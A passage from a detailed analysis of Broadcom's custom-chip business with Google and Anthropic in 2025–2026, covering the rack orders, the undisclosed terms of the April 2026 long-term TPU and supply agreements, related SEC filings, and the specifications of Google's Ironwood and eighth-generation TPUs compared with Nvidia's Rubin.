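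The announcement allowed for fewer than one million chips. It gave that number as a maximum ("up to"), Google wrote of "plans to access" the chips, and neither company disclosed a minimum purchase. The announcement also did not mention Broadcom.

Broadcom had been taking orders from Anthropic for months without naming it. On an earnings call in early September 2025, Tan said that a fourth customer for custom accelerators had ordered more than $10 billion of AI racks (Equibles, *Earnings Call Transcript*, 2025). He introduced it as one of several prospects that Broadcom had been helping with "their own AI accelerators", so a listener could reasonably have concluded that Broadcom had won a new chip design and was becoming less dependent on Google.

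On 11 December Tan identified the customer behind the earlier $10 billion order as Anthropic and the product as Ironwood racks, according to AlphaStreet's *Broadcom Inc (AVGO) Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). He added that Anthropic had ordered another $11 billion worth in the quarter that ended on 2 November, for delivery in late 2026. Both orders, worth $21 billion in total, were for Google's chip. Broadcom had a new customer, but if it lost the TPU to another supplier, it would probably lose Anthropic's later TPU orders as well.

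The $21 billion in orders may be part of the "tens of billions" expansion that Google announced in October, since the second order came in the same quarter. None of the three companies explained how many of the million chips Anthropic would buy through Broadcom and how many it would rent from Google, so adding the two amounts could count the same chips twice.

Broadcom makes less profit on $21 billion of racks than on $21 billion of chips. Tan called the deal a "system sale", in which Broadcom takes responsibility for the whole rack. Chief financial officer Kirsten Spears said a rack contains more parts that Broadcom buys from others and passes on to the customer, as it already does with the memory on its accelerators. She expected gross margin to fall as a percentage of sales when deliveries began in the second half of the year, but total profit to rise.

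These were still very large orders, and other companies might follow. In November 2025, The Information reported that Meta was in talks to spend billions on TPUs for its own data centers from 2027 (Reuters, *Meta in talks to spend billions on Google's chips, The Information reports*).

### Broadcom's order book before the agreement

On the December call, Tan put Broadcom's AI backlog at $73 billion, to be delivered over the next 18 months. About $53 billion of that was for XPUs, and about $20 billion was for switches, optical parts and other components. If Broadcom counted Anthropic's racks entirely as XPUs, they made up about 40% of the XPU backlog. Broadcom did not disclose Google's own orders, which were in addition to Anthropic's.

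Tan said that $73 billion could be seen as the minimum revenue for the period. Customers had to order only six months to a year ahead, so they could still add orders for delivery near the end of the period. The backlog is a little less certain than a minimum, because customers can delay or cancel orders, but the first results were in line with the $73 billion figure. Broadcom (2026) reported AI revenue of $8.4 billion for the quarter that ended on 1 February 2026, up 106% from a year earlier and slightly above its forecast of $8.2 billion. It forecast $10.7 billion for the next quarter. Those two quarters would account for about $19 billion of the $73 billion, leaving an average of $13.5 billion for each of the remaining four.

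In March 2026 Tan claimed that Broadcom had a path to more than $100 billion of AI chip revenue in fiscal 2027, over five times its fiscal 2025 AI revenue of $20 billion. The figure does not appear in Broadcom's written results of 4 March, which gave a forecast for only one quarter. The December backlog covered only the first half of fiscal 2027, and even if Broadcom had delivered all of it in that one year, it would have been $27 billion short of $100 billion.

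Other suppliers expected a smaller market. A month earlier, Tsai had estimated the market for custom data-center chips at $50 billion to $70 billion in 2028, a year later than Tan's forecast and for the whole industry. The two figures are not directly comparable. Tan's presumably included network chips and memory bought from others, while Tsai's covered only the market MediaTek could serve, and he admitted that he had not done a detailed analysis. Even so, the two are hard to reconcile fully. Tan's forecast depended on a few customers continuing to increase their orders very quickly. Going by the available estimates, Google was the most important of them.

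### What each side could gain from a long contract

Neither company had publicly explained by March 2026 why it might want a long contract, so the motives here are inferences from their circumstances.

Google's most obvious reason was supply. It was short of computing capacity, Broadcom already had the TPU in volume production, and MediaTek's first version was only just nearing production. Broadcom was also competing for TSMC's most advanced wafers on behalf of several customers. Tan said in December that Broadcom had not yet run short of them but that "time will tell". He also said it was building its packaging plant in Singapore for security of supply as well as cost. A supplier can justify such an investment more easily if it knows a large customer will still be there in five years, and Google would want a claim on the capacity for its own chips.

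Google also needed to know which chips it would have, because a new chip takes years to get from first design to production and data centers need power and cooling to match. Outside customers made this more pressing, since a company that adapts its software to TPUs will want some assurance that better TPUs will follow. Google Cloud said Anthropic planned to use them "for years to come".

Broadcom mainly needed to settle whether Google would keep using it to design TPUs, which had been in doubt since 2023. Its $73 billion backlog ran until about the spring of 2027, and Google was supposedly thinking of leaving that same year. A commitment to several future generations would settle whether Broadcom would design the chips after that, which further short-term orders could not do, however large. Such a commitment would probably have been worth having even if it let Google keep using MediaTek,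 because losing part of the TPU work would hurt Broadcom much less than losing all of it.

Each side would also give something up. Google would find it harder to threaten to leave, which had presumably helped it in the argument over price, though it could still point to MediaTek's lower charges. Broadcom might have to accept a lower margin, or reserve capacity that it could otherwise sell at higher prices during the shortage.

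## April 2026: what was signed, what was disclosed and what was not

On 6 April 2026 Broadcom announced that it had signed two long-term agreements with Google. It did so in a Form 8-K, which American public companies file to report news between quarterly results. *Form 8-K* (2026) covers both agreements in one sentence and a separate deal with Anthropic in a second paragraph. Most of the rest is a standard warning that forecasts may be wrong. Hock Tan signed the filing, and Broadcom attached neither contract.

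The agreements made it likely that Google, which had reportedly considered dropping Broadcom in 2027, would keep using it for TPUs after that year. It was still unclear how much of the work Broadcom would get, and Tan gave only a partial answer when an analyst asked in June.

### The wording of the filing

Broadcom Inc. says that it and Google LLC "have entered into" the agreements, so the contracts are signed. In the Anthropic paragraph, by contrast, Broadcom describes the parties as still "in discussions" with possible financial partners. Google LLC is the Alphabet subsidiary that runs Google's business. Broadcom does not name Alphabet as a party, which probably makes little practical difference. The cover page gives 6 April as the date of the earliest event reported, so the companies presumably signed on that day or shortly before.

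Under the Long Term Agreement, Broadcom will "develop and supply" custom TPUs, which covers both stages at which a design partner earns money. If the contract had covered only development, Google could have taken the finished design to TSMC itself, while a supply-only contract could have been limited to chips Broadcom had already designed. Broadcom didn't disclose how Google pays for either stage.

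The chips are for "Google's future generations of TPUs". The plural means at least two generations, but Broadcom did not claim all future generations or every chip within one. A generation can include several chips, as the fourth included a separate version for inference, so Google could give one chip to Broadcom and another to MediaTek without contradicting the filing. Google announced its eighth generation that same month, and it is unclear whether it counts as "future".

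Under the Supply Assurance Agreement, Broadcom will supply "networking and other components" for Google's "next-generation AI racks". Broadcom did not specify the components. The agreement's name suggests that Google wanted a promise that the parts would be available, which would make sense because Google expected to be short of computing capacity all year.

For both agreements, the filing lists Broadcom's obligations to develop and supply but no obligation for Google to buy. Google almost certainly promised something, since Broadcom would have had little reason to sign otherwise. The evidence for this is Tan's later statement to analysts that Google had made a commitment.

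Broadcom's ability to keep its promise also depends on its own supply. Its *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report it filed on 9 June, lists $128.1 billion of binding commitments to buy goods and services, mainly inventory, excluding those with a year or less to run. Nearly all of this was for fiscal 2027 and 2028, and only $4 million was for later years. Broadcom did not break the total down by customer or supplier. To supply Google through 2031, however, it still had to arrange most of what it would need for the last three years of the agreement.

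### Which agreement runs to 2031

The sentence about the two agreements ends with "through up to 2031". The words "up to" make 2031 the latest possible end date rather than a fixed one. The agreement could end earlier, for example if some components have shorter terms or if Google has to renew at some point. Broadcom also did not give a month.

The 2031 date comes right after the description of the Supply Assurance Agreement, and grammatically it could apply to that agreement alone or to both agreements. American courts often start from the rule that a limiting phrase applies only to the words just before it, but they drop the rule when the context suggests otherwise. Here a court would look at the contracts, which are not public.

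Journalists differed on whether the 2031 date in the sentence applies to both agreements. Varghese (2026), in the Reuters report *Broadcom signs long-term deal to develop Google's custom AI chips*, applied it to both the chips and the components. Converge Digest's *Broadcom Secures Long-Term Role in Google's TPU Roadmap* (2026) did the same, describing the second agreement as lasting "over the same period" as the first. Pattanaik (2026), in *Broadcom expands chip deals with Google and Anthropic*, applied the date only to the Supply Assurance Agreement. All three articles appeared within a day of the filing and seem to rely on it, so the fact that two of them agree is little evidence that their reading is correct.

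Press reports of Tan's remarks in September also apply the 2031 date to both agreements. His remarks are better evidence because he knows the terms, but a spoken summary can easily merge two contracts. Tan had already merged them in June, when he told analysts about "a long-term agreement" to supply several generations of "TPUs and AI networking" (MarketBeat, *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026).

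Both agreements probably run to about 2031. A buyer that plans chips and racks together would want the contracts to end at the same time, and nobody has reported a different date for the TPUs. But Google could fill a rack with TPUs from another supplier and still need Broadcom's network parts, so a promise of parts until 2031 doesn't by itself guarantee Broadcom any TPU work that late. If the date does cover TPUs, and Google keeps announcing one generation a year, it has time for about five more after the eighth.

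### The first reactions

Broadcom's shares rose about 3% in extended trading after the filing. At around $326 a share, the average price Broadcom paid in its February buybacks, a 3% rise on its roughly 4.76 billion shares would add about $45 billion to the company's value.

It is impossible to tell how much of that was due to Google, because Broadcom disclosed the Anthropic deal, for about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027, in the same filing. The 3.5 gigawatts is for Anthropic and is not the size of Google's order, though the shared filing makes the two easy to confuse. Broadcom began the paragraph about the Anthropic deal with the word "Separately".

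Varghese reported that the companies had not disclosed the financial terms, and quoted Anthropic on its own deal but did not quote Google. News coverage in April generally included Broadcom's announcement of the agreements and Anthropic's comments on its part, but nothing from Google.

In June, two months after the agreement, Blayne Curtis of the investment bank Jefferies told Tan that there was "a lot of concern about share within that customer", meaning how much of Google's business Broadcom would keep. Investors evidently did not think that Broadcom had a contract for all of Google's TPUs, which would have ended that concern.

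### Why Broadcom filed it under "other events"

Broadcom reported the agreements under Item 8.01 of Form 8-K. Boardroom Alpha, a firm that indexes these filings, lists Item 8.01 as the item for other events and Item 1.01 as the one for entering a material agreement. Broadcom's use of Item 8.01 doesn't mean that it considered the agreements minor or that they weren't binding.

Item 1.01 is for material agreements outside the ordinary course of business. Broadcom's ordinary business is selling chips, so a contract to sell chips normally doesn't belong there, however large. The US Securities and Exchange Commission makes an exception for a contract on which the company's business substantially depends, such as one to sell the major part of its products.

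Broadcom apparently decided that this exception did not apply, though it gave no reason in the filing. Its revenue figures make that decision defensible. Broadcom estimated that its five largest end customers together accounted for about 45% of its revenue in the quarter that ended on 3 May, so Google alone must have accounted for less. Broadcom also warned that losing any one of those five could materially harm it. A contract can therefore be ordinary in the legal sense and still matter a lot to shareholders. Item 8.01 is optional, and companies use it for events they think shareholders will consider important.

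Because Broadcom reported the agreements under Item 8.01 instead of Item 1.01, it did not have to summarize their material terms. It could decide what to include, and it included very little.

In July 2026 Broadcom filed another Form 8-K, about long-term agreements with Apple for custom chips. According to Boardroom Alpha's summary, these also end in 2031. The date may therefore reflect how far ahead Broadcom was willing to commit to large customers that year, rather than Google's plans for particular TPUs.

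### The missing terms

| Term | What is public |
|---|---|
| Price | Nothing |
| Volume | Nothing |
| Number of TPU generations | More than one |
| Exclusivity | Not mentioned in the filing; Tan expects Google to use other suppliers too |
| Minimum purchases | Not mentioned in the filing; Tan described a "very substantial" commitment in dollars |
| End date | 2031 at the latest, at least for the network parts |
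| Grounds for ending the agreements early | Nothing |

Broadcom could have disclosed more about its agreement with Google. In the paragraph on Anthropic, it gave an amount of capacity and a starting year, and said that Anthropic's use of the capacity depends on its continued commercial success. It gave no amount or condition for Google. Google may have insisted on this, since its other suppliers would find Broadcom's prices and volumes useful in their own negotiations.

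The undisclosed purchase volume would matter even if the price were public. Broadcom warns investors that when a customer agrees to buy a specific quantity, or an agreed share of its needs, the prices often apply "regardless of the volume of products purchased", and that such customers sometimes buy less than Broadcom expects. Google could therefore have negotiated a large-volume discount that it would keep even if it bought less. Whether Broadcom accepted such a clause is unknown.

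The grounds for ending the agreements could matter even more. Some of Broadcom's customers can cancel without giving a reason, a right called termination for convenience. Broadcom says that customers with this right generally do not use it. But Google could turn to its other suppliers if it cancelled, and an agreement until 2031 would be worth far less to Broadcom if Google could end it at six months' notice.

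Broadcom also didn't disclose what happens if a chip is late or performs badly, or whether Google may give another design partner a layout that Broadcom made. If Google can do that, it could change partners more cheaply at the end of a generation, or even during one.

### A commitment in dollars

On the earnings call of 3 June, Curtis asked Tan whether the agreement was for a fixed amount or for a share of Google's business. Tan did not give the total value, which Curtis had not expected to learn, but called the agreement "a commitment that is very substantial in dollars". He said Broadcom would like to win every design in the TPU program, but he fully expected "some diversity of sources" because Google's use of AI computing was growing so much.

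Tan's remarks are the most informative public statement about the terms. They show that the deal is not exclusive, although it is commonly described that way, because Tan would hardly expect Google to use other sources if the contract prohibited it. His remark about winning every design also implies that Broadcom still has to compete for some of them. When asked to choose between an amount and a share, Tan twice answered with an amount. The agreement therefore probably doesn't guarantee Broadcom a fixed percentage, although he didn't explicitly deny that it does.

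In an invented example, Google promises to spend at least $20 billion a year with Broadcom. The table compares that commitment with two other contracts Google might have signed, one that gives Broadcom 80% of Google's spending on TPUs and related parts, and one that makes Broadcom the only supplier.

| Google's yearly spending | Broadcom's minimum with a $20 billion commitment | With an 80% share | As the only supplier |
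|---|---|---|---|
| $15 billion planned | $20 billion | $12 billion | $15 billion |
| $25 billion | $20 billion (80%) | $20 billion | $25 billion |
| $50 billion | $20 billion (40%) | $40 billion | $50 billion |
| $100 billion | $20 billion (20%) | $80 billion | $100 billion |

If Google spends $25 billion, the commitment and the 80% share are both worth $20 billion. If its spending grows to $100 billion, Google can meet the commitment while giving four fifths of the work to other companies. Broadcom may win more than its minimum, but it has to compete for the extra work.

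If Google's plans shrink to $15 billion, the dollar commitment is the best of the three contracts for Broadcom, because Google has to buy more than it needs or pay for the shortfall. The commitment protects Broadcom if Google's spending falls, while leaving Google free to choose its suppliers if spending grows. In early 2026 Alphabet was forecasting about twice the capital spending of the year before, so Google could add suppliers without buying less from Broadcom. That may be why Tan seemed relaxed about the prospect.

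Earlier on the same call, Tan made the stronger claim that Broadcom's business with Google would "sustain and grow for the foreseeable future" because of what Broadcom offers it. A fixed minimum would support the claim that the business will be sustained. It would guarantee growth only if the minimum rose every year, and Tan did not say that it does.

Tan also did not say whether the dollar commitment is a yearly minimum or a total for the whole term. If it is a total, Google could buy heavily in the first few years, while chips are scarce, and owe Broadcom little or nothing by 2030. He did not explain what would happen if Google spent less than it had promised.

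A dollar commitment doesn't fix the number of chips either. Tan told another analyst on the call that the price per chip was rising, while the dollars per gigawatt were relatively stable. The same amount of money would therefore buy fewer chips over time, though it might buy about as much capacity.

Broadcom's profit would depend on what Google bought. Kirsten Spears, then chief financial officer, said TPUs were among the products with lower margins, while AI networking had "very rich margins". A billion dollars spent under the Supply Assurance Agreement should therefore bring Broadcom more profit than a billion on TPUs. Tan did not say whether the commitment covers both agreements. If it does, and Google can choose the mix, Broadcom might not mind much if Google bought fewer TPUs and more switches.

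### Chips and racks

Later on the call, Ross Seymore of Deutsche Bank asked whether Broadcom would be selling whole racks or only chips, because racks would lower its margins. "No rack. It's all chips," Tan said. Spears agreed that Broadcom was "in the chip business only". This was a change from December, when Tan had described Anthropic's order as a sale of whole racks.

The answer was about Broadcom's margins in general, but it is consistent with the Google contracts. The Supply Assurance Agreement is for components "to be used in" Google's racks, which implies that someone other than Broadcom assembles the racks. Descriptions of Broadcom as Google's rack supplier until 2031 are therefore probably wrong.

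Tan's answer of "only chips" is best understood as a statement of what Broadcom wanted to sell and record as revenue, because its business still involved racks. In the quarterly report it filed six days later, Broadcom listed racks "in some cases" among its products and warned that large AI customers had asked it to buy complete racks and lease them out. On 8 June it had arranged for the investment firm Apollo to take over some such agreements, covering racks built around Broadcom's custom chips and leased to a customer it did not name. Broadcom remained liable for up to $29 billion if the customer failed to pay.

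### What Broadcom added in its June report

Broadcom did not publish the contracts in that quarterly report either, although the report covers the period in which it signed them. The list of exhibits includes the job offer to Amie Thuener, the incoming chief financial officer, and the terms of Spears's departure, but neither agreement with Google. This is consistent with Broadcom treating the agreements as ordinary sales contracts, which companies usually do not have to publish.

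In a note on revenue in the same report, Broadcom disclosed that on 3 May it had about $164.6 billion of future revenue to which customers were firmly committed under certain multi-year contracts. Three months earlier, Broadcom (2026) had put the figure at $45.0 billion. Broadcom wrote that the new total included "a long-term contract for custom AI accelerators" signed during the quarter, but did not name the customer.

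The $119.6 billion difference between the two totals is not a disclosed price for the Google agreements, and it may include little or none of their value. The timing and description of the increase fit the Google deal, but in April Broadcom also announced a partnership with Meta for several generations of custom accelerators and expanded its deal with Anthropic. Both totals also include software contracts, and the increase is net of three months of deliveries.

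Broadcom leaves a contract out of this total when the customer can cancel for convenience. If the unnamed contract is Google's, the note would imply that Google gave up that right for at least part of what it promised to buy. Tan's "commitment" would then also be firm in the accounting sense.

The increase of $119.6 billion was also much larger than the new orders for the quarter. Tan told analysts that Broadcom had booked more than $30 billion of AI chip orders, about a quarter of the increase. Broadcom did not reconcile the two figures. One possible explanation is that bookings include only orders for particular products, while the larger total also includes money that a customer has promised to spend but has not yet assigned to any chip. A dollar commitment covering several generations of chips, some not yet designed, would create such a gap.

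## The chips and network parts Broadcom was supplying in 2026

In 2026 Broadcom was supplying two generations of TPU. During the quarter that ended on 2 August, it delivered the seventh generation, Ironwood, "in high volume" to both Google and Anthropic and began production shipments of a newer chip, the TPU 8i, to Google. Hock Tan said this in September, as quoted in Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. Google has published fairly detailed specifications for both chips, but much less is public about the network parts.

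### Ironwood, from one chip to a pod

Google made Ironwood generally available to cloud customers in November 2025, seven months after announcing it. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* rates each chip at 4,614 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and half that on 16-bit numbers. Each chip has 192 gigabytes of HBM, which delivers 7,380 gigabytes per second. The links to other TPUs carry 9.6 terabits per second, according to insideHPC's *Google Cloud Announces GA of Ironwood TPUs* (2025), and a pod can have up to 9,216 chips. Multiplying gives the figures for a whole pod:

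- 4,614 trillion × 9,216 ≈ 42.5 quintillion operations per second, or 42.5 exaflops
- 192 gigabytes × 9,216 ≈ 1.77 million gigabytes, or 1.77 petabytes

At roughly a kilowatt per chip, the rate that Anthropic's order implied, a full pod needs about 10 megawatts.

No real workload runs at 42.5 exaflops, usually because memory can't deliver data fast enough, as was the case with the first TPU. Ironwood can do 4,614 trillion operations per second, but its memory can deliver only 7.38 trillion bytes per second, so the chip has to do about 625 operations on each byte to stay busy. Each use of an 8-bit weight counts as two operations, so the chip has to use each weight about 313 times per fetch.

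A language model writing an answer for one user uses each weight at most once per token, which limits the chip to about 0.3% of its peak. Answering 100 users at once raises the limit to about 32%.

The matrix units may also have to wait while a different unit runs some of the steps between matrix multiplications. Slow links and failed parts cause further delays. Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI and infrastructure, writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that Google is aiming for more than 97% "goodput", the share of time a machine spends on useful work, for its eighth-generation training chip. Even at 100% goodput, a chip can run far below its peak speed.

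### Why Google split the eighth generation in two

On 22 April 2026 Google introduced the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference. Vahdat writes that Google had foreseen growing demand for inference several years earlier, and that it decided to specialize because of the rise of AI agents, which work through many steps and call on models repeatedly. Most of the specifications below for the two new chips come from *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026). A petaflop is 1,000 trillion operations per second.

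| | Ironwood | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed per chip | 4.6 petaflops (8-bit) | 12.6 petaflops (4-bit) | 10.1 petaflops (4-bit) |
| HBM | 192 GB | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| HBM bandwidth | 7.4 TB/s | 6.5 TB/s | 8.6 TB/s |
| Memory on the chip itself (SRAM) | 128 MB | 128 MB | 384 MB |
| Links to other TPUs | 9.6 Tb/s | 19.2 Tb/s | 19.2 Tb/s |
| Largest pod | 9,216 chips | 9,600 chips | 1,152 chips |

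Google advertises a full 8t pod at 121 exaflops, nearly three times an Ironwood pod, but part of that increase comes from measuring the 8t with 4-bit numbers and Ironwood with 8-bit numbers. Gupta and Mugazambi say that 4-bit arithmetic doubles the speed of the matrix units, so an 8t chip should reach about 6.3 petaflops at 8 bits, or 1.4 times Ironwood's speed. If the same doubling applies to the 8i, it is about 1.1 times as fast as Ironwood at 8 bits.

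Google also promises up to 2.7 times as much training per dollar as with Ironwood. That is almost exactly the ratio of the two peak speeds in the table, so the promise may depend on customers being able to train in 4-bit arithmetic. Google says large models keep their accuracy at that precision. It promises up to twice the performance per watt for both chips, but gives no wattage and doesn't say which number formats it compared.

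The 8t's memory is slower than Ironwood's. This makes sense for training, which processes thousands of tokens together and so uses each weight many times per fetch. By the same calculation as before, the 8t has to use each 4-bit weight about 480 times per fetch to reach its peak speed, compared with about 290 for the 8i.

Inference also needs memory for the key-value cache, the intermediate results that a language model stores for every token it has processed and uses again to generate each new one. Long documents and long-running agents make this cache very large. That is why the 8i has more HBM and three times as much SRAM, which is much faster than HBM. Vahdat says the SRAM keeps a model's "active working set entirely on-chip". For a large model, this can only be true if Google spreads the model over many chips, since each 8i has 384 megabytes of SRAM, about a tenth of a percent of its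 HBM capacity. Together, 1,024 chips have 393 gigabytes of SRAM.

The two chips also use different networks. The 8t keeps the three-dimensional torus of earlier generations, which works well for training because much of the data moves between neighboring chips. But many current language models are mixtures of experts, which send each token to a few of many specialized subnetworks, and a token's subnetworks may be on distant chips. In a torus of 8 × 8 × 16 chips, the longest route crosses half of each dimension, or 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops.

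For the 8i, Google designed a network called Boardfly:

1. Four chips share a board.
2. Copper cables connect eight boards directly to each other, forming a group of 32 chips.
3. Google's optical circuit switches connect 36 groups, for a total of 1,152 chips, of which up to 1,024 are active.

The longest route is now seven hops. Google says this reduces delays by up to 50% in workloads that communicate a lot. The tradeoff is a much smaller pod, which matters less for inference because separate pods can serve separate users.

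The split between training and inference chips isn't strict, and Google says both can run various workloads. In November 2026, about half a year after introducing the 8t for training, Google announced the TPU 8tx, a system for inference on confidential data. *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family* (Dotson, 2026) describes a secure enclave in the hardware that isolates the customer's data and the model's weights while the chip works on them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*, the 8tx uses the same silicon as the 8t, but with AMD host processors and the Boardfly network.

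### Who works on 8t and 8i

Broadcom works on the 8i, and MediaTek almost certainly works on the 8t. Some press reports in April reversed these roles. Wccftech's *Google Splits TPUv8 Strategy Into Two Chips* assigned the 8t to Broadcom under the codename Sunfish and the 8i to MediaTek under the codename Zebrafish. heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* made the same assignment but qualified MediaTek's part with "reportedly".

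A week after the launch, the market research firm Counterpoint Research reversed the assignment, identifying Zebrafish as the 8t in *MediaTek to Contribute 1 in 4 AI ASIC Server Compute Shipments* (2026). In September Tan said Broadcom was shipping the 8i "ahead of the MediaTek version v8t". Later that month TrendForce relayed a report in the Taiwanese newspaper *Commercial Times* that MediaTek was working on the 8t.

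Tan's statement is the best evidence for the 8i, because he was telling investors what his own company was shipping. He is a less direct source for MediaTek's chip, but Counterpoint had reached the same conclusion more than four months earlier. All of these accounts that use the codename Zebrafish connect it with MediaTek, and they disagree only about which product it became. People may have mistakenly assumed that the cheaper chip was the one for inference, since MediaTek reportedly charged less than Broadcom and Wccftech described Zebrafish as "cost-efficient".

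Zebrafish is probably also the chip that *Economic Daily News* called the v7e in December 2025. The newspaper said the v8e would succeed the v7e, and Counterpoint lists the v8e as the 8t's successor.

Google has not clarified this. It credits its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, with helping to design both chips, but names neither Broadcom nor MediaTek in its launch documents.

It is less clear how much of the 8t is MediaTek's. According to Counterpoint, Google designs the compute die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, and MediaTek provides the input/output die. *Commercial Times* reported that MediaTek was responsible for the input/output design and the "backend design", which normally means physical design, but did not make clear whether that includes the layout of Google's compute die. It is also unclear whether the 8t contains any of Broadcom's circuits.

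Counterpoint, an analyst firm, also reports that Broadcom buys the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) when it supplies a complete TPU and adds 15–20% to the price, but that Google buys the HBM for the 8t itself. The markup does not appear in any public contract. The report is consistent with Tan's statement in September that HBM was among the supplies Broadcom had to secure for its forecasts.

Tan also said that MediaTek's chip, the 8t, "was initiated earlier" than the 8i, and offered its later arrival as proof of how difficult such chips are. The chips' different deadlines weaken that argument. When Google announced the 8t in April, Counterpoint already expected it to enter production in late 2026, so it was not necessarily behind schedule in September. The 8t was also MediaTek's first TPU, while Broadcom had years of practice. Tan's comparison supports the claim that Broadcom is quicker, but it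 doesn't show that MediaTek failed.

### Several dies in one package

The 8t's separate compute and input/output dies are part of a wider change in how companies build large chips. A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer. Chip-printing machines can expose only about 26 by 33 millimeters at a time, so a design with more circuits than fit in that area needs several dies.

Smaller dies also waste less silicon. Suppose a wafer has an average of 0.1 defects per square centimeter, scattered at random. The chance that a die of 8 square centimeters has no defects is e<sup>−0.8</sup>, or about 45%. For a die half that size, it is e<sup>−0.4</sup>, or about 67%. If the factory tests the small dies first and joins only the good ones, it throws away much less of the wafer. (Real chips do somewhat better than this, because designers include spare circuits.)

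The 8i is already a chip of this kind. Gupta and Mugazambi write that its two main processors are on "core dies" and that a circuit that combines their results is on a separate "chiplet die". In November Google announced the TPU 8i Max, which, according to Tom's Hardware, puts two 8i chips in one package. If each 8i has two core dies, the 8i Max has four. One of Broadcom's own designs also has four compute dies, along with an input/output die and six stacks of HBM, according to Wccftech's *Broadcom Unveils “Cutting-Edge” 3.5D XDSiP Technology*. It is not clear that any TPU uses that design.

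Splitting a chip creates a new bottleneck at the boundary between the dies. Suppose an 8i has two core dies, each attached to half of the memory. If the data is spread evenly, half of what each die reads comes from the other die's memory. At full speed, 4.3 terabytes (about 34 terabits) per second cross the boundary, nearly twice what the chip exchanges with all the other chips in its pod. Software can sometimes reduce this traffic by keeping data next to the die that needs it. When the connection is too slow, each die has to wait for data from the other, and adding arithmetic units to either one doesn't help.

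The connection between dies also uses power. If moving one bit takes a picojoule (a trillionth of a joule), moving 34 terabits per second takes 34 watts. Broadcom's newer packaging stacks dies face to face instead of placing them side by side. Broadcom claims that this cuts the connection's power use by a factor of ten, which would save about 31 watts per chip in this example. It also claims that the packaging fits seven times as many signals in the same area as an older stacking method. The savings on a real chip depend on how much data moves between its dies.

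Tan named chip-to-chip links, memory integration and packaging among the reasons Google would stay with Broadcom, according to a transcript from the Taiwanese investment site Statementdog (*博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*). These skills suit a chip like the 8i. But if Counterpoint is right about the 8t, MediaTek also has to make its own die work with one Google designed, so Broadcom can't be the only company Google trusts with such work.

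Packaging also limited how many chips Broadcom could deliver. The finished assembly sits on a substrate, a small, dense circuit board that connects it to the rest of the server, and substrates were in short supply. Tan said Broadcom's Singapore factory would begin producing them in fiscal 2027.

### TPU 8i and Nvidia's Vera Rubin

Tan told analysts in September that the 8i's performance "is comparable, if not surpasses" that of Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest GPU platform. He didn't cite a benchmark or say what he was measuring. His claim is hard to reconcile with the published specifications listed by Tom's Hardware if he was comparing individual chips. The magazine calculated the 8i Max row itself from the 8i's figures.

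| | Peak speed (4-bit) | HBM bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| TPU 8i | 10.1 petaflops | 8.6 TB/s |
| TPU 8i Max | about 20.2 petaflops | about 17.2 TB/s |
| Nvidia Rubin | 50 petaflops | 22 TB/s |

Rubin has five times the 8i's peak speed and about 2.6 times its memory bandwidth. Bandwidth is the fairer comparison for inference, which is often limited by memory. An 8i would match a Rubin GPU on a job that depends on memory bandwidth only if the Rubin ran at 39% of the 8i's efficiency. Part of the bandwidth gap comes from the type of memory. Tom's Hardware reported in April that Rubin uses HBM4, while both eighth-generation TPUs use the older HBM3E. It concluded that the new TPUs did not close the gap with Nvidia or AMD in raw specifications.

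Tan could still be right by some other measure. An 8i has more memory bandwidth per watt than a Rubin if it draws less than 39% of the power, and a customer short of electricity would care more about that than about the speed of one chip. Google hasn't published the wattage needed to check.

He may also have meant whole systems. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 connects 72 GPUs in one server, with a combined peak of 3.6 exaflops. The 1,024 active chips in an 8i pod have a combined peak of 10.3 exaflops. They can all exchange data over fast links, so a very large model might run better on the pod. But the pod has 14 times as many chips, so its higher total doesn't show which chip is better.

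A third possibility is that Tan was comparing them on Google's own models. Google says it sized the 8i's SRAM for the caches of reasoning models and designed Boardfly for those models' communication patterns. A chip built around a few known models can get closer to its peak speed on them than a general-purpose GPU can, though only testing can show how much closer.

In mid-November, Google Cloud's product page, *Tensor Processing Units*, still listed all four eighth-generation systems as "coming soon", so an outsider could not simply rent an 8i and measure it. Tan's claim therefore rested on his word, though his other claim, that the 8i has more memory and bandwidth than Ironwood, agrees with Google's specifications. Broadcom could still have shipped the chips by August, as it reported, because Google has to build them into racks and may use the first ones itself.

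### What "networking and other components" can cover

Broadcom sells parts for almost every stage of an AI network. Tan listed them by distance on the June call, according to VectorShift. Inside a rack, Broadcom's SerDes drive signals over copper cables. Between racks, its Tomahawk switch chips direct Ethernet traffic, and its Jericho chips link clusters in different data centers. For optical connections, it sells lasers, which produce the light, and signal processors, which clean up the data at each end. It also sells switches for PCI Express, the standard connection between a server's processor and its other parts.

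Network parts made up 27% of Broadcom's AI revenue in the quarter that ended on 2 August, down from almost 40% the quarter before, when accelerator shipments were smaller. Those shares cover all of Broadcom's customers.

Google doesn't need all of these parts, because it designs much of its network itself:

| Part | What it does | Where Google gets it |
|---|---|---|
| SerDes on the TPU | Drives the links between TPUs | Broadcom for its own TPUs; apparently MediaTek for the 8t |
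| Optical circuit switch | Connects racks or groups within a pod | Google's own design |
| Host processor | Prepares data for the TPUs | Google's own design (Axion) for the 8t and 8i |
| Ethernet switch chips | Connect pods to each other and to storage | Not disclosed; probably Broadcom, at least in part |
| Network cards | Connect servers to the Ethernet switches | Not disclosed; Google reportedly worked on replacing Broadcom with Marvell |
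| Lasers and optical signal processors | Send data over fiber | Not disclosed |

Broadcom's switch chips have little use in the links between TPUs. In many GPU clusters, the chips send data to each other through a switch. TPUs are wired directly to each other or connected through Google's optical switches, and circuits on the TPU direct the traffic. Broadcom promotes its Tomahawk Ultra chip for connecting accelerators within a rack, but the chip has no obvious use in a TPU pod of this design.

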